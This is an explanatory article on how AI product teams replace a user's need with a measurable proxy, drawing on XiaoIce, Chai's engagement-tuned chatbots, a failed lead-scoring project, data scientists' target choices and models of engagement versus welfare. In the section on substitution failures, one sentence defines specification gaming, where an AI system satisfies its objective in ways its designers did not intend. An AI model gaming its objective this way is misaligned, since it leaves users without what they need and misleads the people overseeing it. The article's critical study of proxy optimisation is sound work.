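# Problem reformulation in AI products: when a user's need is replaced by a measurable proxy

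## From a user's need to a quantity a system can optimise

Problem formulation is the work of turning a broad goal into a task that data and software can handle. Everyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) product has to do it, because a computer cannot act on a goal such as "help lonely people" until somebody decides what to record and what will count as success. Teams usually change the task along the way so that they can solve it or measure the result, and such a change is called a reformulation. Most reformulations are harmless and some are clever, but others lead to a product that does very well at its new task while its users are no better off. Economists, management researchers and psychologists described versions of this problem decades before today's AI products.

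### From loneliness to a number

A user's need is whatever would have to improve in their life for a product to have helped them. For a lonely person, that means being less lonely. A team of developers cannot supply friends, so it offers company through a chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech. This company consists of conversation, which leaves records, so the team can count the messages, the minutes or the days on which the person comes back. The team then tunes the model behind the chatbot until the count rises. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the team ends up trying to increase minutes of conversation, which can increase while the person stays as lonely as before.

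Microsoft took roughly this approach with XiaoIce, a social chatbot it released in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the need as "communication, affection, and social belonging". They optimised the system for conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges between the chatbot and a user in one sitting. XiaoIce averaged 23, which they report is higher than the averages for other chatbots and for conversations between humans.

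Loneliness is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so researchers measure it through something else, such as answers to a questionnaire. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a need or a construct. A questionnaire score is a proxy for loneliness, and the number of turns in a chat is a much more remote one. Turns per session is also a measure of engagement, which means recorded use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent and return visits. An objective is the quantity that a training process or a product team tries to raise, and XiaoIce's objective was turns per session.

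A measure's construct validity is the degree to which it captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, describes measurement error as the difference between a score and the underlying concept, and divides it into random and systematic error. The distinction matters for products with millions of users because random errors tend to cancel out as the data grows, while systematic errors do not. If long chats come mostly from people with empty evenings, a team that treats long chats as evidence of relief will err in the same direction every time, and more data will make its estimate more precise without correcting the error.

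### How a team raises the number

A model is, in effect, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. To train one, developers show it many past cases, each with a recorded answer, and a procedure gradually adjusts the numbers so that the model's guesses move closer to the answers. The recorded answer is called the target variable. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that often nobody has recorded the thing developers care about, so developers look for another variable to stand in for it.

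Chai Research runs an app that lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers used a dataset of 50 million partial conversations to improve the chatbot's replies. Paying people to label every reply would have been slow and expensive, so they took the labels from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply scored 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation stopped there. A second, smaller model learned to predict that label from the text of the conversation. In live use, the chatbot drafted four replies, the smaller model scored each for how likely the user was to continue, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

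To find out whether such a change works, product teams run a randomised experiment called an A/B test. They split users at random, give one group the old version and the other the new one, and compare the results. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, and a clear difference between them is probably due to the change. Many tests find no difference. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes one such test, run on a chatbot built for Amazon's Alexa Prize contest. The developers expected a longer opening chat to lead to longer conversations. Half the users got three opening topics and half got eight. After a week and 1,789 user-rated conversations, the two versions were almost identical on every metric.

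Chai's tests found large differences. Its best systems lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of new users still coming back on the thirtieth day, by more than 30%. Retention is the figure that companies usually want, but it takes a month to measure, so Irvine and colleagues used conversation length as a quick first screen. In other words, they used one proxy to stand in for another. In a thirty-day test they compared three scoring models with a version that had none:

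| What the scoring model learned to predict | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that learned only to keep people writing produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the exact order could be luck, but conversation length and retention clearly did not rise and fall together. Both measure engagement, and nobody had yet asked about loneliness. Conversation length also depended on things that have little to do with companionship. One extra second of delay before each reply shortened conversations by about 3%.

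*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper, concedes that retention may not match the metrics "of true interest". To address this, it measures the average time spent per visiting user, another engagement proxy. An A/B test on that figure can show with high confidence that a new version increased the time people spend, but the team would also have to measure loneliness to learn whether those people are less lonely.

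Irvine and colleagues at Chai hold that the inherent goal of a chatbot for casual talk is to be engaging and entertaining. They did not set out to cure loneliness. Their goal seems right for someone who is bored on a train, and the length of the chat is then a decent proxy for what the user wanted. But chat length, as the app records it, doesn't distinguish a bored user from a lonely one.

### Why reformulation is unavoidable, and often good

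A team has to translate a user's need into an explicit, measurable target, because without one a machine learning model has nothing to learn. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" employees. "Good" is neither explicit nor measurable, so the employer may settle on predicted sales figures, which leave out a lot of what makes a colleague good.

The same translation happens above the level of the model, as Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at The New York Times, described in a 2018 column for Columbia University's Data Science Institute. Companies set goals such as revenue, and product managers turn these into product goals such as monthly active users, or into figures for individual users such as time spent in the app. Wiggins considers all such figures "wrong", because each is an easily measured stand-in for something less definite, but he considers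 some of them useful. He also cites the statistician John Tukey, who preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. Tukey's advice is sound, but a team still needs a measure to know whether its approximate answer is improving.

Sometimes the proxy closely matches the need. XiaoIce, for example, could also help a user book a concert ticket. The user needs a seat at the concert, and the system records a completed booking, which is very nearly the same thing. If the booking goes wrong, the user soon finds out and has good reason to complain. A team that raises the share of successful bookings is almost certainly helping its users, and it can work on that measure for years without having to ask why tickets matter to them.

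Booking also shows that the measure has to suit the need. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) observes that assistants for practical tasks should finish the job and end the conversation quickly, whereas social chatbots take their time and bring up new topics to keep it going. A long conversation is therefore a bad sign for a practical assistant but supposedly a good one for a social chatbot. Zhou and colleagues faced this conflict within a single product, XiaoIce. Adding practical skills often lowered turns per session in the short term because the skills were efficient. They added the skills anyway because they believed a useful companion would keep its users longer.

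### When a reformulation becomes a substitution failure

A substitution failure is a reformulation that meets three conditions: the task has changed, success at the new task does not give the user what they needed, and nobody checks whether it does. The definition does not depend on motive, so a well-meaning team can fail in this way. The software can also do exactly what its designers intended, unlike in specification gaming, where an AI system satisfies its objective as written but in a way its designers did not intend.

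Almost every AI product meets the first condition, so changing the task is not a problem by itself. The ticket booking, for example, changes the task but still serves the need. The second condition is a factual question, and often a hard one. Only research on users can settle whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness, and researchers have since run controlled trials on it. The third condition separates a lasting failure from an ordinary mistake. A team that picks a poor proxy can choose another if it measures the need some other way and finds the discrepancy. This second measurement must track the need more closely than the objective does, so measuring the objective more carefully or on more people is not enough.

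XiaoIce is a mixed case. Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot can easily prolong a conversation, for instance by replying that it does not understand and asking what the user means. They therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months, reasoning that few people return to a boring chatbot. This average discourages short-term tricks, but it still measures only engagement. A second precaution addressed the user's wellbeing directly. The logs contained a conversation of 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns, and the team limited sessions to 30 minutes "for the sake of the user's health".

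There is also some evidence of benefit. Shum and colleagues say that users reported a more positive outlook, emotional support and a sense of social belonging. These reports may well be honest, but people who volunteer praise are a poor sample of all users, and without a comparison group we can't tell how the same people would have felt without the product. Zhou and colleagues, however, hold that a social chatbot's long-term success "needs to be measured by its user engagement". A team that defines success this way has no measure that could show the product is failing to help. On this evidence, XiaoIce meets the first condition, may or may not meet the second, and comes uncomfortably close to meeting the third.

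### Older versions of the idea

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), a management paper first published in 1975, starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. In one of its examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward research. Human employees know what their employer hopes for, and some will do it unrewarded, but a model in training has no such knowledge unless its data or target reflects what its developers hope for.

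Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, question whether the mismatch is folly. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewards which look inconsistent may reflect this. The same applies to AI products, whose makers need income as well as satisfied users. A gap between the objective and the need may be a deliberate compromise, but someone then has to monitor the goal that the reward leaves out.

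Goodhart's law dates from the same year as Kerr's paper and concerns what happens to a measure when it is used for control. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and other disturbances would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He had remarked at a conference in Sydney that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based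 it on only limited observation.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *Improving ratings* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The evidence supports a more cautious claim, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. For example, long chats may be a fair sign of enjoyable ones until a company trains its chatbot to produce long chats. But a substitution failure can also occur without this decline, because the proxy can be poor from the start.

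Attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one, offers a partial explanation of why capable people fail to notice when a proxy replaces a need, which neither Kerr nor Goodhart explains. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) proposed it as a general account of intuitive judgement. In his Nobel lecture, Daniel Kahneman illustrated it with a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students then judged their whole lives by their dating.

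Kahneman doubts that people generally answer an easier question because they have reinterpreted the original one, as the students would have done if they took the question about happiness to be about their love lives. He grants that this sometimes happens, but people who notice the difference between the two questions revise or drop their answer. They usually don't notice, because the easier answer comes to mind quickly, feels relevant and is often nearly right. For example, blur is a good guide to a mountain's distance except on unusually clear or hazy days.

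A product team deliberates for months, so the mental mechanism can hardly be the same. But managers seem to do something similar, which accounting researchers call surrogation. They lose sight of what a measure represents and act as though the measure were the thing itself. In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that this tendency was weaker when managers' pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal (*Lost in translation*, 2012). Their *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) reported that it was also weaker among managers who had helped to select the strategy. Neither condition holds for a product team whose managers hand it a single engagement figure.

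## How product teams choose the problem they will solve

Managers sometimes give a team its metric, but often the team has to choose one itself, with incomplete data and colleagues who want different things. Passi and Barocas observed this at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of field notes. Their paper follows one project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp.

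### How a good lead became a credit score

CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a poor credit score or little credit history. They fill in a form, usually online, and CarCorp sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers who may arrange a loan. The project manager, Brian (all names are invented), wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

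CarCorp had no settled definition of lead quality. Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they narrowed the question to how likely a person was to buy or finance a car after CarCorp passed on their details. Quality thus came to mean "financeability". But dealers have different rules for approving loans, so one dealer may accept a person another refuses. The team therefore decided to predict which dealer would finance which person and match them up.

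For that, the team needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists declared the matching task impossible without this information and urged the business team to invest in collecting it. In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute for dealers' decisions in the existing data.

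They chose the credit score, which weighs heavily in such decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so the new plan was to predict everyone else's. The scores it did have were approximate ranges from partner companies, because American law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. The partners also drew their ranges differently. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500, and a model can't be trained on overlapping categories.

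The business analysts then suggested a shortcut. Market research and some industry wisdom indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the model only had to separate people above 500 from those below. This removed most of the overlaps, but not the range from 476 to 525, which straddled the line and contained many people. Alex, the data scientist, tried various ways of separating them, and his best models did slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex could not tell whether it would help until the company bought it, and the company decided not to. It halted the project two months later.

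Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for financeability, which stood in for quality. Errors build up along such a chain. If each of the three proxies were right for 90% of people, and their errors were independent, all three would be right for only about 73%. The accuracy of Alex's models didn't reflect these errors, because it measured only how well the models predicted whether a person's credit score was above or below 500.

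Ron, a business analyst, later explained the failure by saying that everyone who applies to CarCorp has trouble getting credit. He said people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as gambling, divorce or an unstable income in the past, which the company has no way of recording. This plausibly explains why a model could not tell a score of 490 from one of 510, but not why CarCorp could not improve its leads. Ron described the original goal clearly in the same interview, but by then he thought the team's failure was that it had not solved the last problem in the chain.

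The change of target would also have affected the people on the list. Almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer in the matching version, but people with scores below 500 might never have reached one in the credit-score version, even if some dealers had financed people like them before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have reproduced whatever prejudices the dealers had. They observe that the team never debated which version was fairer. The available data, the cost of more data and the needs of the business determined the choice.

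The project left out the borrower's need from the start, before any of these substitutions. Someone who applies to CarCorp presumably needs a car and a loan they can repay, but the project began because CarCorp wanted to keep its paying customers, the dealers. These aims overlap, since borrowers want to be approved, and Passi and Barocas accept that people with bad credit sometimes depend on such intermediaries. But a person who took out a ruinous loan would have counted as a good lead at every stage of the project. Better data on dealers' decisions would have fixed the problems with the substitutions, but that person would still have counted as a good lead.

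### Making do with the data at hand

CarCorp was a single failed project. To see how data scientists choose targets more generally, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them for *Measurement as Bricolage*, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then reasoned through a hypothetical one. Most were working with data collected for another purpose. "Bricolage", a term from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, means making things out of whatever is at hand.

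The interviewees judged a possible target by five criteria: validity, predictive performance (how accurately a model can predict it), simplicity (how easily the team can explain and maintain it), portability (whether the same definition will work in another school or hospital), and resources (the time, money and staff it requires).

These criteria often conflict. One data scientist in education built a model that combined several signals to estimate how engaged students were. The product managers and software engineers distrusted it when its estimates contradicted what they believed about their new features, and they asked what it was really measuring. That's a fair question about any measure, but they seem to have asked it only when they disliked the estimates. The data scientist went back to measuring single outcomes, which colleagues regarded as "hard data", but still thought the combined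 model was more valid.

When a target falls short on one of the criteria, data scientists change it. Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways of doing so, which they call piggybacking, composing, swapping, bridging and refining.

Piggybacking means borrowing a target, or a measure of success, from earlier work. A data science team at a large education company was developing software to score essays from one to six. The team adopted the best-known measure in the field, quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the software's marks with those of human markers. It penalises each error by the square of its size, so a mark that is two points out counts four times as much as one that is one point out. Software tuned to this measure can score better by avoiding the ends of the scale. The team's model gave twos, threes, fours and fives but never a six, and some frustrated students submitted 30, 40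 or even 60 attempts in pursuit of a perfect score. The team eventually switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against some chance of a top mark, even though the original model was more accurate by the field's standard.

Composing means combining several records into one target. A researcher wanted to estimate the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students, which no school records. The researcher built a model to predict each student's school grades from their standardised test scores, and treated the difference as effort:

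work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

A student whose grades fell below the prediction was therefore counted as having a poor work ethic. Some evidence supported this. While teaching a first-year class, the researcher found that students with low estimates were more willing than others to copy homework, and the estimates also matched who stayed on and graduated. But the difference between actual and predicted grades includes everything that affects grades apart from what the tests measure. A student who works nights to support a family may get lower grades than their test scores predict and may also be more likely to drop out, so the researcher cannot use graduation figures to tell that student from a lazy one.

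Swapping means replacing the outcome altogether, as CarCorp did when it moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores. Another interviewee set out to predict the health complications of diabetes, beginning with heart disease. Heart disease was hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was strongly related to the blood and urine measurements already in the data. Those measurements came so close to defining kidney function that it was unclear whether the model was predicting the outcome or just reproducing it. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

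Bridging means using an easily collected measure but checking it against a better one. An online learning company had changed its lessons and wanted to know whether the changes helped weak readers, but it had reading-test scores from only a few schools. Its data scientists trained a model to estimate a student's test score from how the student worked through one early lesson. They checked the estimates against the real scores, then used the model to identify weak readers at the other schools. The new lessons helped those students a good deal. The data scientists used the test scores as the second, closer measurement needed to guard against a substitution failure.

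Refining is the smallest kind of change. A data scientist who needed to find diabetic animals in veterinary records discovered that vets could recognise the disease but could not state a rule for it. The data scientist wrote a rule, checked the clinical notes with a vet to find animals it had misclassified, and added a condition to correct the error. They repeated this 20 or 30 times and stopped when the rule covered the main features of the disease, accepting that about one case in ten would still be misclassified.

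### Why accuracy thresholds hold and validity gives way

Guerdan and colleagues found that their interviewees applied some of the five criteria much more flexibly than others. They tolerated doubts about validity if a target was simpler or cheaper, or if the decision at stake seemed minor. Several had a fixed cut-off for predictive performance. The researcher who studied work ethic would not continue with a project unless the model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7.

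AU-ROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a model predicts each student's risk of dropping out, its AU-ROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen student who dropped out a higher risk than a randomly chosen student who did not. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A cut-off of 0.7 requires the model to rank at least 70% of such pairs correctly.

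Accuracy measures such as AU-ROC compare a model's predictions with the recorded target, not with the quality the team cares about. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a nurse's careful assessment of who needs care with an AU-ROC of 0.66, and next year's medical bills, which some developers have used as a stand-in for illness, with an AU-ROC of 0.8. If the threshold is 0.7, the team will drop the nurse's assessment and keep the bills. The team can keep a target despite doubts about its validity, but not if the model misses the accuracy threshold. Over several rounds of changes, this favours targets that are easy to predict from the data the team has.

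Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of a standard "standard erosion", and they found signs of it in several projects. They suspect that the standard for performance stays fixed because a single number expresses it, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. The interviewees could see flaws in a measure. When asked whether the length of a hospital stay would be a good measure of how ill patients are, one immediately pointed out that someone may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. But the interviewees had no agreed point at which a flaw should stop a project.

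One data scientist did abandon a project, a model to identify patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone who came to a general clinic. An early version predicted test results accurately, and colleagues were keen to finish it. Then the data scientist realised that the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor, while the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. An accuracy threshold would not have revealed this problem, and the team could not find a way round it. The data scientist only later came across a biostatistics method designed for this situation.

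Guerdan and colleagues argue against requiring teams to follow the textbook order of defining a quality, designing a measure of it and only then collecting data. Most teams can't collect the data they would like, and even when they can, it may not be right to. The data scientist at the online learning company did not want to give pupils more tests, because they would take time out of an already crowded school year. A team also can't always foresee which targets will work before it has handled the data. Guerdan and colleagues compare making a team fix its target before training any model to blindfolding it. They would rather have teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the outset and abandon a project that cannot meet them all.

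The reading project supports their case, since its improvised measure answered a useful question that the company could not otherwise have afforded to ask. Their proposal would also have given the coeliac project a reason to stop that did not depend on one person's alertness. But it is harder to apply than an accuracy threshold, because a team has to find a way to judge validity before it can set a minimum. The evidence is also limited to fifteen people's descriptions of their own work. All of them came from education or healthcare, and they were recruited through the researchers' professional networks. Guerdan and colleagues note that companies whose income depends on user engagement may apply different criteria.

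### Choosing what counts as a good answer

Many companies now build products on rented large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Their teams may never choose a target variable, because they don't train the model, but they still have to decide what counts as a good answer. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who develop or evaluate such products (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026).

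One practitioner, who worked on case-management software, called a meeting after noticing that colleagues meant different things by quality. Designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while engineers meant something else. The group dismissed relevance as too hard to measure and settled on "groundedness", which is whether an answer is based on the documents the customer supplied. Product managers found it the easiest to understand, and it was the option people "were rejecting the least". But an answer can be faithful to the documents and still be useless to the person who asked the question. The measure also did not lead to any action, because nobody would say what the team should do about a score of 0.5, or whether a bad score would be a reason to withdraw the product.

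Another interviewee's team chose the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. The team wanted a single number that colleagues could follow even if they did not know what an F1 score was. Both teams chose a measure partly because it was easy to talk about, which does not ensure that it reflects what users need.

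Some teams learn more by watching people. An interviewee who worked on a voice interface for cars described sessions in which users thought aloud while trying it. The system would do something only roughly related to the request, and the engineers would call it a bug, but the user would be delighted. Van der Maden and colleagues consider informal judgements of this kind a necessary part of evaluating language models. But such sessions cost money, and an interviewee on another project said that at an early stage user studies matter only insofar as they help the project win funding.

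### When trying another target takes seconds

CarCorp's team spent months on a few formulations. Software can now train and test a model for a new target almost immediately. Language models also write such analyses, a practice that *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines. Faster trials could help a team find a target that is both valid and predictable, but they could also make it easier to pursue accuracy at the expense of validity.

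To find out which happens, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, ran an experiment with 48 students who had all taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each participant played a data scientist at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems so that the university could offer them therapy, and the other was to find students whose academic performance had dropped.

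The data contained no direct record of who needed therapy. Participants instead built a target from ten yes-or-no survey items, using one item or joining two with "or", which made 55 possible targets. Some items, such as frequently feeling worried about one's mental health, were clearly relevant, while others, such as frequently washing one's hands or shopping for groceries online, were not. The researchers had chosen the items so that the less relevant ones were generally easier to predict. For any target, the software trained a model and showed its sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model caught.

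Each participant used two of the four versions of the software, so 24 people tried each version. The basic version offered no recommendations. The second ranked targets by relevance, which it estimated by using a language model to compare each target's wording with the goal's. The third ranked them by sensitivity. The fourth used both measures and put first the targets that no other target beat on both.

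People who saw the ranking by sensitivity and people who saw no recommendations both chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant than those chosen by people who saw relevance scores. In both groups, the average relevance of the chosen targets was more than one standard deviation below that of the groups with relevance scores. People without recommendations tended to start with highly relevant targets and then drift towards those with higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias", and suggest that people pursue the goal that has a number attached because it is easier to track. They also suggest that people may stay closer to the relevant targets when each trial takes a long time. If so, the slower tools that teams used in the past would have limited this drift.

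The participants did not seem to notice the drift. Whichever version they used, they rated their final choice moderately relevant on average and were about equally satisfied with it. One participant, who used the ranking by sensitivity, said they changed a decision after seeing that other targets scored higher, and only then gave "more thought" to why those targets might be relevant.

Guo and colleagues built the conflict between relevance and sensitivity into the task, so the experiment shows how people behave when the two conflict, not how often they do. The participants were students, and experts might hold more firmly to what they know. Two of the groups could also see the score used as the main measure of relevance on their screens, which may have inflated their results. When the researchers recalculated relevance from the participants' own judgements, the pattern was similar but weaker.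 The ranking by sensitivity still led to clearly less relevant choices, but the shortfall for people without recommendations was no longer statistically significant. The effect of the ranking is therefore the better supported of the two findings, and an earlier version of the study with 20 participants (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025) had results in the same direction.

Guo and colleagues recommend that such tools display an estimate of relevance next to the accuracy figure. This seems to work, and people who saw both took no longer to decide than the others. But the estimate is itself a proxy, because it measures only how similar a target's wording is to the goal that someone typed in. At CarCorp, where the goal was to supply dealers with better leads, a target such as "the dealer approves the loan" would probably have scored well, even though neither the goal nor the target covers whether the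 borrower can repay.

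## Whether a user's choices show what the user needs

The claim that CarCorp overlooked what borrowers needed is easy to defend, because hardly anyone wants a loan they can't repay. Such a claim is harder to defend when users seem content. For example, someone might chat with a companion chatbot until 3 a.m. and be glad of it, or a student might ask a chatbot for the answer to a homework problem but not the explanation. Both got what they chose, so anyone who says the product failed them must mean something by "need" other than what users choose, and must have some way of finding out what it is.

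### Four things "need" can mean

A person's need might be what they do, what they ask for, what they would endorse on reflection, or what makes their life go better. Economists call the preferences people show through their actions "revealed preferences" and the ones they report "stated preferences".

Endorsement on reflection can be explained using a description by the philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. He describes the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The entry notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be.

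Philosophers also disagree about welfare, meaning what makes a person's life go better. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sorts their theories into three families. The first identifies welfare with mental states such as happiness, and the second with getting what one prefers. The third lists goods, such as health, education and friendship, that are said to benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

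A user who chats with an AI until 3 a.m. may keep typing, ask for more and say afterwards that they are glad they did. Their behaviour and their words agree, but they might not endorse the chat on reflection. They may feel differently at 8 a.m. after four hours' sleep, or after a hundred such nights. Whether the chat improves their life also depends partly on which theory of well-being is right. If happiness is what counts, the pleasure of the evening has to be weighed against tiredness the next day. If friendship counts in its own right, it matters whether the user would otherwise have spent the time with friends or lying awake.

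The student's behaviour and request agree too, but they reveal very little about what the student needs. A student who must soon pass an exam without the chatbot would probably, on reflection, want the explanation. Another student could type the same words but already understand the method and only be checking the result.

### The argument for trusting choices

Standard economics, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes it, uses a person's ranking of the alternatives in two ways. The ranking explains what the person chooses, and the aim of welfare economics is to help the person move up it. Applied to an AI product, the argument runs as follows:

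1. Someone who keeps using a product is choosing it over the other things they could be doing.
2. People choose what they prefer.
3. People prefer what they believe is best for them.
4. These beliefs are mostly right.
5. So a product that people use more is doing them more good.

There are good reasons to think that a user's choices show what the user needs. Users know things about their lives that no product team can see, and they live with the results of a bad choice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) also cites some evidence, a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains compared with a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. But they measured consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Economists usually estimate this from people's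 choices, so the finding partly relies on the assumption that choices show what benefits people.

A choice also ranks only the options that were available. The simplest method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for inferring preferences counts an option as at least as good as another if the person picks it from a set containing both. If nobody else is awake at 3 a.m., choosing the chatbot shows that the user prefers it to lying in the dark, but not that it is as good as a friend. The app has no record of whether a friend was available.

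Some economists treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices, which makes it true by definition that people choose what they prefer. This protects the second premise but weakens the third, because if "prefers" just means "chooses", we need a separate reason to think that people choose what is good for them. Often they aren't trying to. The student, for example, may want a quick answer so that they can look after a younger brother. Because concern for others, ideas of justice and loyalty to tradition all influence choices, the encyclopedia entry concludes that preference can't be closely tied to both choice and welfare. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, argues that "preference" has two senses, one closely connected only with choice and the other only with welfare.

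The premise that people's beliefs are mostly right is a factual claim. For example, a student may believe that reading an answer teaches as much as working it out, and researchers can test whether it does.

### When more use means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without much wanting to. The host sees the nearly empty bowl and kindly refills it. Like the host, the platform in the model means well. It tries to maximise its users' welfare rather than its own profit, but it observes only their behaviour.

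The user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user consumes a series of items, which could be videos, posts or, for a chatbot, replies. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
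- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. A high q means that interest lasts a long time.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested. There is always one item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Each is worth v − W, where v is the item's value and W is the value of the time it takes.

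In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. There is one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Each of these has no value and costs W. Putting the phases together gives:

use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) is added in the line for use and subtracted in the line for welfare. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, each extra item adds one to use and subtracts W from welfare. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the expected welfare of a visit is below zero.

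Suppose that v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. Use is then 2 + p/(1 − p) and welfare is 4 − p/(1 − p):

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

An A/B test that compared p = 0.5 with p = 0.75 would show sessions growing by two-thirds, and the team would presumably launch the new version, even though welfare would have fallen by two-thirds. If the team kept making such changes, use would peak at the point where the user gets nothing from the visit, and one more would make the user quit "cold turkey".

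A platform can't tell from session length which situation it is in, or whether the person chatting at 3 a.m. is benefiting. Sessions also average six items if nothing is moreish and the reflective self's interest lasts longer (p = 0 and q = 5/6), but then welfare is 12 instead of 0.

Use and welfare can also diverge without any impulse. For a student who needs one clear explanation, a tutoring product with p = 0, v = 3 and q = 0.5 gives use of 2 and welfare of 4. A product that spreads the same lesson thinly, again with p = 0, might have v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. Use then rises to 5 and welfare falls to 2.5, because the student needs longer to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises use is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

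Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping content may also be more valuable. If v in the example is 3 + p instead of 3, welfare rises slightly as p increases, peaks at about p = 0.29, and then falls. Maximising use comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

The model shows that good intentions are not enough, but Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit it to data, so it does not show how often real platforms are in this position. It also assumes, optimistically, that a user's reflective self correctly estimates what a visit is worth and stays away from a bad one, so on average no user in the model ends up worse off than if the product did not exist. Real people can spend years misjudging what their visits are worth.

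*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes a recommender system that similarly distinguishes an item's lasting value from its instant appeal. The system did better than ones that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, but neither test could show whether it improved users' lives.

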